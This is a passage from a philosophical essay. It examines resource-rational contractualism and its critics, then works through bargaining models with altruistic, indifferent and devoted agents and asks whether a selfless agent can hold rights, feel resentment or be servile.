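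Both players get nothing if the responder refuses, so the Nash solution is an even split in every society. If people everywhere worked out that solution afresh, offers would not vary so much. They seem to have treated the game like something familiar from daily life, such as a gift, a trade or a joint hunt. Resource-rational contractualism can explain this, because it allows people to reuse terms from earlier dealings, but so can any theory on which people learn local customs.

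Levine and colleagues add that people who split a windfall equally with a stranger don't generally value strangers as much as themselves. Nobody gives half of their wages to a passer-by. They conclude that equal division is a standard for a narrow class of situations and doesn't express a general concern for everyone's welfare. This seems right, but it leaves open whether people adopted the standard by agreeing on it.

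### Agreements that people call immoral

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory. One of them, Malter and Metcalfe's *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, reported data that seem to contradict it. Participants were asked about two scenarios, each with a solution that game theory counts as rational, the Nash-optimal outcome. In one scenario, over 80% considered this outcome immoral. In the other, the most common answer was that it was immoral.

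An outcome can be rational in this sense and still seem wrong, as in the case of the herder whose well dried up. Under the Nash solution, his neighbour can charge about 15 goats for her water, which leaves his family too few to live on. People may correctly predict that he would accept this price and still condemn her for charging it. If so, they are not judging the price by what the two would actually agree to.

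Levine and colleagues had raised a similar difficulty in their original article. A worker with no better option may accept a very low wage in terrible conditions. Bargaining theory predicts the deal, and both sides gain from it, but many people think it is wrong. They add that many people feel some pull towards the view that any deal is acceptable if both sides consent. The theory explains this second reaction well. To explain the first, they suggest that people may be thinking of a bargain over rules for the whole society, in which each person is sometimes the weaker party or, as behind Rawls's veil, doesn't know which side he will be on.

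This suggestion is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. The low wage is acceptable if people imagine the worker bargaining with his employer, but not if they imagine everyone bargaining over rules in advance. Unless the theory specifies beforehand which bargain people will imagine, it can explain either verdict. Gauthier's proviso, which kept coercion out of the bargaining, raised a similar worry.

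Levine and colleagues revise some of their ideas in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), their reply to the commentaries, and accept that the critics have clarified the theory's limitations. They had never claimed to explain every moral judgement, and the original article excludes the condemnation of victimless acts, such as eating forbidden foods. It also excludes the duty parents feel towards their children, which it attributes to natural selection.

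Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the exceptions go well beyond this. People also make moral judgements about animals and those not yet born, and a theory of agreement can't easily explain these judgements. He adds that Levine and colleagues exaggerate how much rule-based and consequentialist theories leave unexplained. Concern for a suffering animal, for instance, needs no special explanation if people simply care about suffering.

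The original article offers two explanations that might extend to such cases. People may apply a standard more widely than bargaining requires, as when a shopkeeper treats a tourist he will never see again like a regular customer. They may also be kind to those who can't bargain because this makes them look like good partners to those who can. Habit may well explain the shopkeeper's behaviour, but it is a less convincing explanation of judgements about animals. If cruelty to a stray dog seemed wrong only because people had extended a standard meant for bargainers, they should become less sure of their judgement once they noticed that the dog can't bargain, and few people seem to. Reputation explains why people benefit from being kind to the helpless, but only if onlookers admire such kindness, and that admiration itself needs explaining.

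### Whether agreement is the ideal

In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier raise a more general objection. Levine and colleagues treat rules and other shortcuts as approximations to an agreement, but one could equally treat them as approximations to the best overall consequences. People who can't calculate all the effects of their acts might do the most good by keeping promises, respecting property and asking what would happen if everybody did the same.

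Levine and colleagues argued that moral rules fit agreement better than they fit the aim of benefiting everyone impartially. People usually think a promise binds until both parties agree to drop it, even if breaking it would do slightly more good. People's concern for others also depends on their role and on how useful the relationship is, which would be odd if impartial benefit were their aim.

A consequentialist can explain much of this. Promises would be worthless if people broke them for every small gain, and children probably do better when one teacher has special responsibility for them. Because both sides can appeal to the long-run benefits of a practice, listing more everyday rules won't settle much. More useful cases are those where one arrangement produces the larger total benefit but leaves the same people worse off every time. The answers about Steve and Carol suggest that people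 don't simply maximise total benefit in a single case, but a consequentialist could say that participants were following a generally useful rule about compensation.

In *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, Fu and Mei question whether people reach new agreements when circumstances change. Levine and colleagues had given the COVID-19 pandemic as an example, because people began with broad rules, such as isolating completely, and later made exceptions for small groups of friends or for going without a mask outdoors. Fu and Mei reply that the moral changes of the pandemic led to lasting disagreement, which they attribute to group identity, emotion and people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe.

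This is a bigger problem for the claim that renegotiation brings people closer to agreement than for the claim that people imagine agreements. Two people can each imagine what everyone would accept and get different answers, because each assumes that reasonable people think as he does. The theory therefore needs to predict mistakes as well as agreements. If people imagine bargains, they should misjudge most often when they misunderstand what the others want.

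### How people reach the answer

Even if people's judgements match what bargainers would accept, they may not be imagining a bargain. Another commentary makes this point in its title, *Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process*. A cricketer can run to where the ball will land without calculating its path. Similarly, people might sense when one person is taking too much at another's expense, and this sense might usually agree with bargaining theory. André and colleagues' evolutionary model, which predicts judgements that maximise a Nash product, would be compatible with this.

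Evidence from children is inconclusive. Levine and colleagues report that preschoolers already think it acceptable to cause someone a small harm to spare the same person a larger one. Children may work out that the person would agree, or they may do something simpler and compare the two harms. Levine and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether children make such judgements only once they can reason about agreements.

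People also have to choose whom to make agreements with. Kuhlmeier and Dunfield argue in *The third axis* that the theory "starts too late in the process", because a contract is no use unless the parties are reliable. This applies the familiar point about partner choice to how people think, and it adds to the theory more than it contradicts it. The addition matters because someone who hears what Hank did may care less about whether the neighbour got fair terms than about whether Hank is the kind of man who paints other people's houses for money. This might be one reason so many participants wanted him to refuse. Levine and colleagues admit in their original article that they haven't explained how people decide who is "in on the bargain".

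Limited brainpower may not explain which method people use either. Kardos notes in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* that people's quick, rule-like judgements keep influencing their decisions even when the theory predicts that more careful thought will replace them. If someone has plenty of time, understands that the neighbour would be delighted with half a million dollars, and still thinks Hank must leave the house alone, they probably aren't using the rule to save effort.

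### Experiments that could separate the theories

The ten tokens could help separate judging by agreement from judging by total benefit. Suppose Ana and Ben know in advance that they will divide ten tokens twice. In one version, each token is worth $1 to Ana and $2 to Ben both times. In the other, the values swap for the second division, so those tokens are worth more to Ana. Participants who have nothing to gain then say which division is right.

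| How participants judge | If Ben always gains more per token | If they swap |
|---|---|---|
| By the largest total | Ben gets all the tokens both times | Whoever gains more gets all ten |
| By what the two would agree to | Five each both times | Whoever gains more gets all ten |
| By a rule of equal shares | Five each both times | Five each both times |

If they swap, Ana and Ben each get $20 by taking turns but only $15 by splitting the tokens equally both times, so both should agree to take turns. If Ben always gains more per token, Ana has no reason to let him have them all. So people who judge by agreement should change their answer between the two versions, while people who follow only one of the other methods should not. A consequentialist might object that Ana would stop cooperating if she never got anything, which would reduce the total later. The experimenters could answer this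 by making clear that the two will never deal with each other again.

Levine and colleagues suggest another experiment, which would tell the people who wanted Hank to refuse every offer that the neighbour is away but would be happy with suitable compensation. Those who were only following the rule about property should still want Hank to refuse, while those who had imagined an outraged neighbour should change their minds. Researchers could combine this with the design of *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, which tests whether higher stakes make people imagine a bargain instead of applying a standard rule. If participants still wanted Hank to refuse when a great deal was at stake and they knew the neighbour would be happy, it would be much harder to describe their rule as a shortcut to agreement.

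To find out whether people imagine the bargaining itself, experimenters could make the neighbour a skilled haggler. Suppose he has no stronger claim than anyone else and no better alternatives, but he is patient and usually gets 80% in deals of this kind. Participants would predict what he and Hank would settle on, then say what Hank owes him. If people judge by imagining the actual negotiation, both answers should be near 80%. If they predict 80% but say that Hank owes about half, they are leaving out the haggling. They might be imagining an idealised bargain between equals, or using a sense of fair shares that involves no bargaining. To tell these apart, the experimenters could ask participants to judge while doing a second task that makes it hard to think about what other people want. This should disrupt an imagined bargain much more than a sense that half is fair.

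## What happens to bargaining when one party wants nothing for itself

Bargaining theory takes for granted that each party wants something for itself. Hank and his neighbour could both gain from a deal over the house, and both players in the ultimatum game want the money. Pollak (2022), in *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, points out that economists use altruism to explain charity and parents' care for their children, but go back to assuming egoists in formal models of bargaining. To find out how the theory treats selfless people, one has to change the bargainers' preferences and redo the calculations, as the following examples do with invented numbers.

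Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, uses a formula that helps to sort the possibilities. A person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of how well she does herself and how well someone else does. If she gives the other person no weight, she is a pure egoist. If she gives herself no weight, she is a pure altruist. Different weights produce agents that people might all call selfless:

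- An indifferent agent gives no weight to anyone, so no outcome matters to it.
- A devoted agent gives weight to its partner and none to itself.
- An impartial altruist gives everyone the same weight, including itself.

Only the indifferent agent and the devoted agent have no interests of their own. The impartial altruist has interests, but gives them no more weight than anyone else's.

### An agent with nothing to gain

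Suppose Ben and an indifferent flatmate, Iris, have 10 units to split, and both get nothing if they don't agree. Iris's gain is zero whatever she receives, so the Nash product is zero for every split and can't be used to select one. Gauthier's rule fails too, because it divides Iris's concession by what she stood to gain, which is zero.

The Nash solution gives no answer if Iris doesn't care about the units at all, but it gives her half of them if she cares even slightly. If she valued each unit a thousandth as much as Ben does, she would still get 5, because scaling down her utility doesn't change which split makes the product largest.

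One could argue that Ben should take all 10, since this makes him better off and Iris no worse off, and no other division avoids waste. But Iris has no reason to agree to it, because she would be just as content with no agreement. Ben can't offer her anything she wants or threaten her with anything she fears, so the punishments Hobbes relied on wouldn't influence her.

Hubin (1991), in *Non-tuism*, discusses people whose preferences leave no room for mutual gain. He says any plausible bargaining theory will then select only the no-agreement outcome, which it would be unnatural to call a bargain. He thinks a contractarian should conclude that no moral restrictions hold between people in strict competition, instead of asking what they would have agreed to with different preferences. Gauthier had hoped for moral constraints that apply "whatever preferences individuals happen to have". Hubin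 thinks that if Gauthier meant this literally, he can't combine it with a contractarian theory that makes morality rationally binding.

### An agent that wants what its partner wants

Now suppose Ben's flatmate is Dora, who is devoted to him. Each unit Ben gets satisfies her as much as it satisfies him, so if he gets *y* units, the Nash product is *y* × *y*, which is largest when he takes all 10. Gauthier's rule gives the same answer. Neither of them concedes anything in this agreement, if it can be called one, because they had no conflict to settle.

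That harmony depends on what Dora wants for Ben. If Ben wants to spend his 10 units on cigarettes, and Dora wants whatever he wants, she will buy them. If she wants him to be healthy, she will argue with him. Hubin notes that parents often have wishes about what their children want, as well as about whether they get it. So an agent can want nothing for itself and still have plenty to negotiate about with the person it cares for. Dora could also be a tough negotiator on Ben's behalf, since nobody could buy her off with something for herself.

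If everyone were like Dora, it is unclear what anyone would want. Seglow, a political theorist, calls a world of perfect altruists a logical impossibility, because everyone would attend only to other people's preferences and have none of their own. His example is two altruists arguing over the last seat on a bus ("After you", "No, after you!"). His argument holds for people who only want others to get what they want. But if each passenger cares about the other's tired legs, both want something definite, though they may still both end up standing.

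### Caring a little

Most people fall somewhere between egoism and devotion. Suppose Ben cares only about his own share, while Ana counts her share fully and adds Ben's share at a lower weight, *a*. If Ben gets *y* of the 10 units, her satisfaction is

(10 − *y*) + *ay*, which equals 10 − (1 − *a*)*y*.

If they reach no agreement, both get zero, so the Nash product is *y* × [10 − (1 − *a*)*y*]. This is zero when *y* is 0 or 10/(1 − *a*), and it peaks halfway between. So Ben gets 5/(1 − *a*), up to the maximum of 10.

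| Weight Ana gives to Ben's share | Ben gets | Ana keeps | Ana's satisfaction | Her satisfaction with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (spite) | 3.33 | 6.67 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |

At a weight of 0.5, Ana still cares twice as much about her own share as about Ben's, yet she gets nothing. The formula counts her satisfaction from Ben's share as a gain to her, so it gives him more. If she were spiteful, she would get a larger share. Gauthier's rule still leaves her 3.33 units at a weight of 0.5, and she gets nothing only when she cares about Ben's share as much as her own.

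Ana loses so much by caring about Ben's share because he doesn't care about hers. If both give the other's share the same weight, and that weight is less than 1, the Nash solution is again 5 units each. If her weight is 0.5 and his is 0.25, he gets 8.33 units and she gets 1.67.

Pollak analyses bargaining between spouses without relying on the Nash formula. He assumes that an altruistic spouse has a favourite division, in which both spouses get something. Suppose the wife would keep 6 units out of 10 if she decided alone, and the husband would keep 7 and leave her 3. They might settle on any share for her between 3 and 6. They won't settle on 2, because both would rather she had 3. Altruism therefore rules out some of the bargains that egoists might make, and Pollak shows that it adds no new ones.

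If the wife wants to keep only 4 and the husband only 3, they still disagree, but now each wants the other to have more. The economist Gary Becker called this excessive altruism. If both prefer the same division, they have nothing to bargain over.

Pollak thinks altruism explains why spouses with little bargaining power often do better than egoistic models predict. Married women in England and Wales could not own property until 1870, and fewer than a thousand couples a year divorced there before 1918. A wife had few alternatives, so an egoistic husband could have left her with very little. Custom or a wife's relatives may have restrained some husbands who felt no affection, so the support spouses give each other through permanent disability is better evidence of altruism. An egoist might help with a short illness because he expects his wife to do the same for him, but he has no such reason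 to care for her if she will never recover.

### The altruists' dilemma

Pollak's example of excessive altruism is O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi". A poor husband sells his watch to buy combs for his wife's hair, while she sells her hair to buy a chain for his watch, so neither can use the present they receive.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each give the other a present that leaves the giver 3 units worse off and the receiver 2 units better off. The table shows how well off each ends up, not counting any pleasure they take in the other's good fortune.

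| | Ben gives | Ben doesn't give |
|---|---|---|
| Ana gives | Ana −1, Ben −1 | Ana −3, Ben 2 |
| Ana doesn't give | Ana 2, Ben −3 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |

If Ana cares only about Ben, she will give, because her present makes him 2 units better off whatever he does. Ben reasons the same way about her, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each is tempted to help. Both give, and both end up at −1 when they could have stayed at 0. This is a worse result by their own standards, since each wanted the other to do well.

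Ana and Ben could agree to give no presents this year, and both would be glad if the agreement held. But each would be tempted to secretly buy something for the other. So agents that want nothing for themselves can need an agreement and find it hard to keep. The problem Gauthier set out to solve arises whenever people have different aims, even if no one wants anything for themselves.

Devotion often works better than this. If a present costs 2 and is worth 3, two devoted people who give each other presents each end up 1 unit better off, while two egoists keep their money and gain nothing. In the original table about cleaning, two devoted flatmates would both clean. The altruists' dilemma arises only when a gift costs more than it is worth and the giver cares much more about the receiver than about herself. In the earlier example, Ana gives only if she counts Ben's welfare more than one and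 a half times as much as her own.

### What impartial people still have to settle

Impartial altruists would not buy the presents, because a gain of 2 doesn't make up for a loss of 3. They are like Hume's "second selves", who would not need fences or contracts. In the *Treatise* he writes that enough benevolence in people, or enough generosity in nature, would "render justice useless", because nobler virtues would take its place. He mentions religious enthusiasts who tried to hold all goods in common but went back to private property when selfishness returned.

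Morris quotes similar remarks by Aristotle, who said that friends have no need of justice, and Hegel, who described marriage as a contract to rise above the standpoint of contract.

Hume is convincing about rules that protect people from one another, but people also use rules to coordinate. Two impartial parents with a sick child might both stay at home, or both go to work because each expects the other to stay. They don't disagree about anything, but they would still benefit from a rota.

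Impartial people can also disagree about what to do. In *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (1995), Kavka challenges James Madison's remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", arguing that morally perfect people could still disagree about the facts and about what matters most. For example, two relief workers might care equally about everyone in a village and have enough money for either a well or a vaccination programme. One thinks dirty water kills more people, and the other thinks measles does. Even if they agreed on the numbers, they might disagree about whether saving a few lives matters more than sparing many people a painful illness. If each spends half the money on what he thinks best, the village gets an unfinished well and too few vaccines.

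People who trusted each other completely could perhaps vote or toss a coin and accept the result, with no government to enforce it. But they would still have to agree to use that method, so they would need agreements even if Hume is right that they wouldn't need fences. Their agreements would differ from the bargains in the earlier theories because neither relief worker is asking for a share. Splitting the difference would be worse for the village than letting either worker decide, though it often makes sense when people are dividing goods.

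### When kindness weakens a threat

One reason people keep agreements is that they expect to lose something if they cheat. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruism can weaken this expectation. Altruists are easy to exploit, and they may be very reluctant to punish someone who betrays them.

Suppose Ana and Ben face their original cleaning dilemma every week. If Ana is an egoist, she can threaten to stop cleaning if Ben shirks, and he will believe her because she would rather get 0 than clean alone for −1. But if she gives his welfare a weight of 0.6, the 2 units he gets by shirking while she cleans are worth 1.2 to her, so cleaning alone leaves her with 0.2. Since that is better than 0, she will keep cleaning and Ben can safely shirk, even though she would have had 1.6 if they had both cleaned and got 1 each.

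Ben benefits from Ana's kindness, but when both flatmates are kind, both can lose. Suppose each can do nothing, basic cleaning or a thorough job for the other. Basic cleaning leaves the person who does it 2 points worse off and the other 10 points better off. For a thorough job, the figures are 6 and 15. If both do a thorough job, each gains 9 points a week. After each week, there is an even chance that one of them will move out, so on average they can expect one more week together.

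Two egoists can keep up the thorough cleaning. Ben could save 6 by doing nothing for a week, but Ana would then do nothing for the rest of their time together, so he would lose 9 on average.

If Ana and Ben each give the other's welfare a weight of 0.25, neither can credibly threaten to do nothing, because the basic cleaning takes 2 in effort and whoever does it values the other's benefit at 2.5. The worst Ben has to fear is that both will do only the basics, which still leaves each with 8 a week. If he drops to the basics this week, he saves 4 in effort and counts Ana's loss of 5 as 1.25, so he gains 2.75. Later, each will lose 1 on average, and he counts the two losses together as 1.25. That is too little to deter him, and Ana reasons the same way. They therefore do only the basics and get 8 each, while the two egoists get 9.

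The caring pair would still do much better if neither flatmate could punish the other. They would get 8 each, and the egoists would get nothing. Because they care, they avoid the worst outcome, but they also can't make a threat strong enough to reach the best one.

The economist James Buchanan described a related problem, the Samaritan's dilemma. Suppose a mother has a grown son who could take a job that pays 6 but takes effort he counts as a loss of 2. If he has no money, she will give him 5. He gets 4 by working and 5 by staying idle, so he stays idle. She would do better to give him 2 at the start and refuse to give him more. He would then take the job and end up with 6, and she would save 3. This works only if he believes she could watch him go hungry. Bernheim and Stark suggest that altruists may do things they would otherwise avoid in order to discourage exploitation. For example, the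 mother might put all her savings into a house she doesn't need.

This mother would benefit from acting first, but Becker's "rotten kid theorem" describes cases in which an altruist does better by acting last. Suppose a father divides the family's money equally between two children at the end of each year. His selfish son could make 2 units by doing something that costs his sister 6. The family would have 4 fewer units, and the son's half would shrink by 2, so he doesn't do it.

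In *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, Dijkstra (2007) works out when each order succeeds. An altruist who acts first can get the result she wants only if small changes in what the selfish person does affect nobody but himself. An altruist who acts last can get it only if the selfish person can't change how much she must give up to make him slightly better off. The idle son lowers that amount, because a hungry man benefits more from each unit of help. An earlier version (Dijkstra 2002) adds that when an altruist acts last and fails, the result is also wasteful, since someone could have been better off without anyone else being worse off.

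Real families seem to cooperate less than Becker's theorem predicts. Pollak cites a laboratory experiment by Peters and others in which parents and children cooperated less than predicted, though more than strangers did.

### Whether to leave affection out of the bargain

Since the Nash solution penalises care and rewards spite, one might want to exclude both from bargaining over moral rules. Gauthier does this by assuming non-tuistic preferences, meaning that the parties take no interest in each other's interests. Morris quotes his remark that just terms meet the concern in feminist thought "that sociability not be a basis for exploitation". But Gauthier also thought that trust and affection could flourish once people were free to choose whom to care about.

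Dimock (1999) likewise argues in *Defending Non-Tuism* that we would be better off if we excluded our concern for others from bargaining over the social contract, but not if we stopped caring about them altogether. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, she thinks the danger of exploitation is greatest for women, because most cultures train girls to put other people's well-being ahead of their own.

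Ana's case supports Dimock. At a weight of 0.5, Ana gets a satisfaction of 5 when her concern for Ben counts in the bargain and 7.5 when it doesn't. So even though she cares about him, she has reason to hire a lawyer who will consider only her share. Gauthier needs this kind of argument because it doesn't assume that exploitation is wrong. But Ben gets 10 units if her concern counts and only 5 if it doesn't, so he has reason to insist on counting it. They might both agree to exclude it if neither knew who would care more, but Gauthier's bargainers do know.

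Hubin thinks Gauthier has to completely drop the assumption that bargainers don't care about each other (non-tuism). Gauthier had complained that principles chosen in special circumstances, like those behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, give actual people no reason to comply. Hubin objects that not caring about the other bargainers is also a special circumstance. In a reply to his critics, Gauthier provisionally suggested giving non-tuism a smaller role in his theory, but Hubin argues that this doesn't go far enough.

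Hubin's objection is weak in Ana's case, since she would gladly keep to an even split. It is stronger against terms that require people to punish each other. Strangers might sensibly agree that whoever misses three turns of cleaning has to move out, but if Ana loves Ben, she won't throw him out. The objection also applies to Dora. If the terms give her 5 units, she will probably give them to Ben.

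Morris and Hubin both discuss a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan in which two boys find a cake. One wants all of it and the other wants to share it equally, so an adult proposes a compromise in which the first boy gets three quarters. Hubin makes this precise by supposing that the second boy cares only about equality, measured by dividing the smaller share by the larger. If neither boy gets any satisfaction without an agreement, Gauthier's rule gives the first boy about 62% of the cake, because it treats the second boy's wish for equality as one more demand to compromise on. The Nash solution gives them half each. So counting a concern for others can penalise the person who has it, though it doesn't always do so.

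Gauthier also suggested that counting people's concern for others would count some preferences twice, once for the person who has them and once for anyone who cares about that person. Dimock doubts that this is the real problem. She discusses an example by Bob Bright in which one bargainer, C, values B's gains half as much as her own and doesn't care about A. When the three divide 12 units, Gauthier's rule gives A and B 4.8 each and C 2.4. Without C's concern, each would get 4. A therefore can't complain that B gets special treatment, since A gains just as much. Under the Nash solution, however, A gets 4, B gets 8 and C gets nothing. C loses under both rules, so the better argument for excluding her concern is that it makes her easy to exploit.

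But Gauthier can't easily say that Ana has been exploited, because he holds that what is valuable for a person depends on her preferences. In the table with Ana and Ben, Ana always gets exactly half of the satisfaction she would get from taking all 10 units, even when she keeps none of them. Judged by her preferences, the bargain treats her no worse when she cares about Ben than when she doesn't. Anyone who objects that she has been left with nothing must think that her own share matters in a way her preferences don't capture. Morris suspects that Gauthier can defend the assumption of self-interest only by giving up his subjective account of value.

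Morris suggests another reason to set some preferences aside. When judging whether a social practice is justified, we shouldn't rely on preferences that the practice produced. For example, if a woman was raised to put her husband first, her contentment is poor evidence that the marriage customs she grew up with are fair. This is a good reason to discount concern for others that people have been trained to feel. But a mother's love for her baby can also leave her with less than a fair share, and the reason doesn't apply to that love if it would exist without any training.

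Jean Hampton proposed testing a personal relationship by asking what terms we would accept if we set aside the emotional benefits we get from it. Radzik (2005), in *Justice in the family*, defends the test against critics who call it arbitrary and hostile to women's values. Dimock (2008), in *Why All Feminists Should Be Contractarians*, goes further, arguing that feminists should accept Hobbesian contractarianism because it can explain what is wrong with patriarchy.

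Hampton's test works for Ana because she wants things besides Ben's happiness. If she sets aside her love for him, she still wants a clean kitchen and her own share of the units, so she can see that a bargain that gives him everything is bad. Dora wants only Ben's happiness. If she sets that aside, she has no preferences left, like Iris, and so no reason to reject any terms. A test of what she would accept therefore can't show that she is servile or that Ben shouldn't take everything she offers, though one may still think so.

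## Whether a selfless agent can take part in moral life

Dora bargains badly, but she might still be a good person. She tells Ben the truth, keeps her promises to him and nurses him when he is ill. But she will never complain if he breaks a promise to her, and if nobody can let her down, she may not be fully taking part in morality.

People take part in moral life in several ways. Suppose Ben's former landlord wrongly keeps his deposit. The landlord owes Ben the money, and Ben can claim it. A neighbour can judge that the landlord has behaved badly, and a lawyer can represent Ben by demanding the money on his behalf. Most adults do all of these things at some time. An agent with no interests of its own may be able to owe things to others, judge their conduct and represent them without being able to claim anything for itself, or these other roles may make no sense for an agent that can't make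 claims.

### Kindness without complaint

Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, imagines Nowheresville, where people are as kind as human nature allows but hardly anyone has rights. He adds other parts of moral life one by one, leaving rights out. Drivers have a duty to stop at red lights, but they owe this to the law and not to each other, so when two collide, neither has a grievance against the other. Good servants deserve rewards and are grateful for them, but they don't feel wronged if none come. People marry and sign contracts, but they owe performance only to God or a sovereign. Feinberg compares this with a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy is happy to apologise to his father, but he resents apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother is someone he can wrong.

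The people of Nowheresville may use force or trickery to get what they want, but they never claim it as their due. Feinberg thinks this is a serious loss, because having rights lets people "look others in the eye" and feel equal to anyone. He suggests that respecting a person may simply mean thinking of him as someone who could make claims.

Dora would fit in well there. When Ben breaks his promise to wash up, she doesn't feel he owes her anything, because she would rather he rested. If Feinberg is right about respect, Ben can be fond of her and grateful to her, but it is hard to see how he could respect her.

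That argument may be too hasty, since Feinberg himself points out that people can have claims they never make, through ignorance or reluctance. A creditor who never asks for his money still has a right to it, so Dora's silence doesn't show that she has no rights. A better argument is that her rights would have nothing to protect. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg defines a right as a claim to something and against someone, and argues that only beings with interests can have rights, since nobody can act on behalf of a being for whom nothing is better or worse.

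*Feinberg's Two Concepts of Rights* (2005) argues that Feinberg's theory of what rights are is in tension with his account of who can have them. We can see the difficulty by comparing Dora with a baby, who has interests but can't claim anything. Dora can speak for herself but has no interests. If rights exist to protect interests, the baby has them and Dora doesn't. If they exist to give people control over what others must do, Dora has them and the baby doesn't, because only Dora can hold Ben to his promise or release him from it.

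*Claims and self-respect*, a set of Pomona College course notes, suggests that self-respect might require only the ability to criticise, not the ability to make claims. Dora can tell Ben that it is wrong to break promises without demanding that he keep this one. But a bystander could tell him that too. On Feinberg's account, if Smith owes Jones five dollars, anyone can point out that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones or someone speaking in his name can claim it. If Dora can only criticise, she has no more say over Ben's promise than a bystander does, even though he made it to her.

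### Nothing to forgive

Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* starts from how much people care about others' attitudes toward them. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson calls feelings like resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to other people's goodwill, ill will or indifference. They rest on a demand that others show us some regard. He contrasts them with the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or avoid. He says we can negotiate with a person we see this way, but we can't reason with him. If so, two parties could strike a bargain without having much of a moral relationship.

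Resentment on one's own behalf seems to require a stake in how others behave. Iris doesn't mind what anyone does to her. Dora minds Ben's contempt only if it has an effect such as stopping him from eating what she cooks. According to Strawson, we forgive people when we give up our resentment after they disown the attitude that caused it. Dora has no resentment to give up, so she can't forgive Ben. If he apologises for shouting at her, she can only tell him that it didn't matter, and he may find this less comforting than forgiveness.

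One could reply that Dora might resent contempt even if it did her no further harm. Strawson notes that the injury in deliberate rudeness lies mostly in the attitude itself. But if she minds Ben's contempt for its own sake, then she wants his respect for her own sake, and that is an interest of her own.

### Nothing to restrain

If morality mainly stops people from pursuing their own interests at others' expense, there is nothing for it to restrain in an agent without interests. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant considers the related case of a holy will, such as God's, which always wills what the moral law requires. He thinks the word "ought" doesn't apply to such a will, because it never experiences the law as a command. Human beings do, because they have inclinations that pull the other way.

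But an agent can want nothing for itself and still be far from holy. Dora might lie to Ben's employer to get him a day off, or push past sicker patients to get him to a doctor. She needs moral restraint as much as a selfish person does. Nothing tempts Iris to do wrong or attracts her to doing right. Whether she could do her duty anyway depends on whether reason alone can move people to act, as Kant believed and Harman did not.

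Kant doesn't place the holy will outside morality either. It acts on the same law as everyone else but doesn't need to be commanded. If he had doubts about Dora, they would concern her motive. As Feinberg explains, Kant thought that kind acts do good but have moral worth only when the thought of duty moves the agent. By that standard, a mother who looks after her child purely out of affection does no better than Dora, however many interests of her own she has.

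### Nothing to object to

Under Scanlon's test, people may object to a principle only because of what it would do to their own lives. Suppose the principle is that whoever minds housework least should do all of it. Ana can object that she would lose her evenings. Dora would lose hers too, but she has no other use for them, so she seems to have no grounds to reject the principle.

The principle probably fails anyway, because nobody can see how much someone else minds washing up. People would gain by exaggerating, and honest people would end up with most of the work. They can reasonably reject the principle, so Ben can't use it to justify leaving everything to Dora. But it would be odd if Ben wronged her only because somebody with more to lose might have been in her place.

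Because Scanlon's test depends on the reasons people have, it protects a woman with an aching back who never thinks to object to doing all the cleaning, but not an agent for whom cleaning isn't bad in any way.

Dora can object for her own sake to a principle that would stop her from looking after Ben, because it would frustrate what she cares about most. Joseph Butler, whose case against explaining motives by self-love is the subject of Moran's *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* (2025), wrote that love of one's neighbour is as much one's own affection as self-love is. But Dora still can't object for her own sake to principles that let Ben use her.

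### Servility

In "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he chooses and moves to another city for his job without counting her own friendships as a reason to stay. She forms few interests of her own and ranks those below his. She is content and believes that serving her family is a woman's proper role.

Hill thinks the wife is servile because she doesn't understand or properly value her own moral rights. He doesn't object to her helping her husband. Someone who knew she was her husband's equal and gave up a job for a good reason wouldn't be servile. Hill gives the Kantian argument that a person who respects morality has to respect the rights it gives everyone, including her own. So the wife's attitude is a moral failing as well as a disadvantage to her.

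Hampton (1993), in *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, describes an acquaintance she calls Terry, who was pregnant with twins while looking after two small boys and doing most of the housework. Terry's husband worked long hours at a law firm. She looked exhausted. One twin died in the fourth month, and the other was born three months early with serious medical problems. Hampton blamed the husband for not helping. A friend disagreed, saying that Terry had a good marriage and that women like herself and Terry accepted that most of the childcare and housework was their job.

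Hampton holds that helping others is commendable only if it is connected in the right way to the helper's will and her conception of herself. She remarks that airlines have to tell parents to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children. She thinks philosophers neglected duties to oneself partly because nearly all of them were men, who could see that their own morality was too self-regarding but not that other people might need a very different correction.

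Dora's arrangement with Ben would pass Hampton's contract test, but Hampton's theory doesn't rest on preferences alone. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, she takes from Hobbes the idea that people may legitimately have an interest in themselves, and from Kant the idea that persons have intrinsic worth. A relationship is just when it distributes benefits and burdens in a way that respects each person's worth. By this standard, Dora's relationship with Ben is unjust whatever she prefers, because she does all the work and he gets all the benefit.

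Some feminist contractarians don't want to assume intrinsic worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2002 article by Ruth Sample for the view that a Hobbesian theory can show what is exploitative in caring relationships without that assumption. Such a theory may well be able to show this in Terry's case, since she gets a bad deal once her health is counted, but it can't in Dora's, because she gets exactly what she wants.

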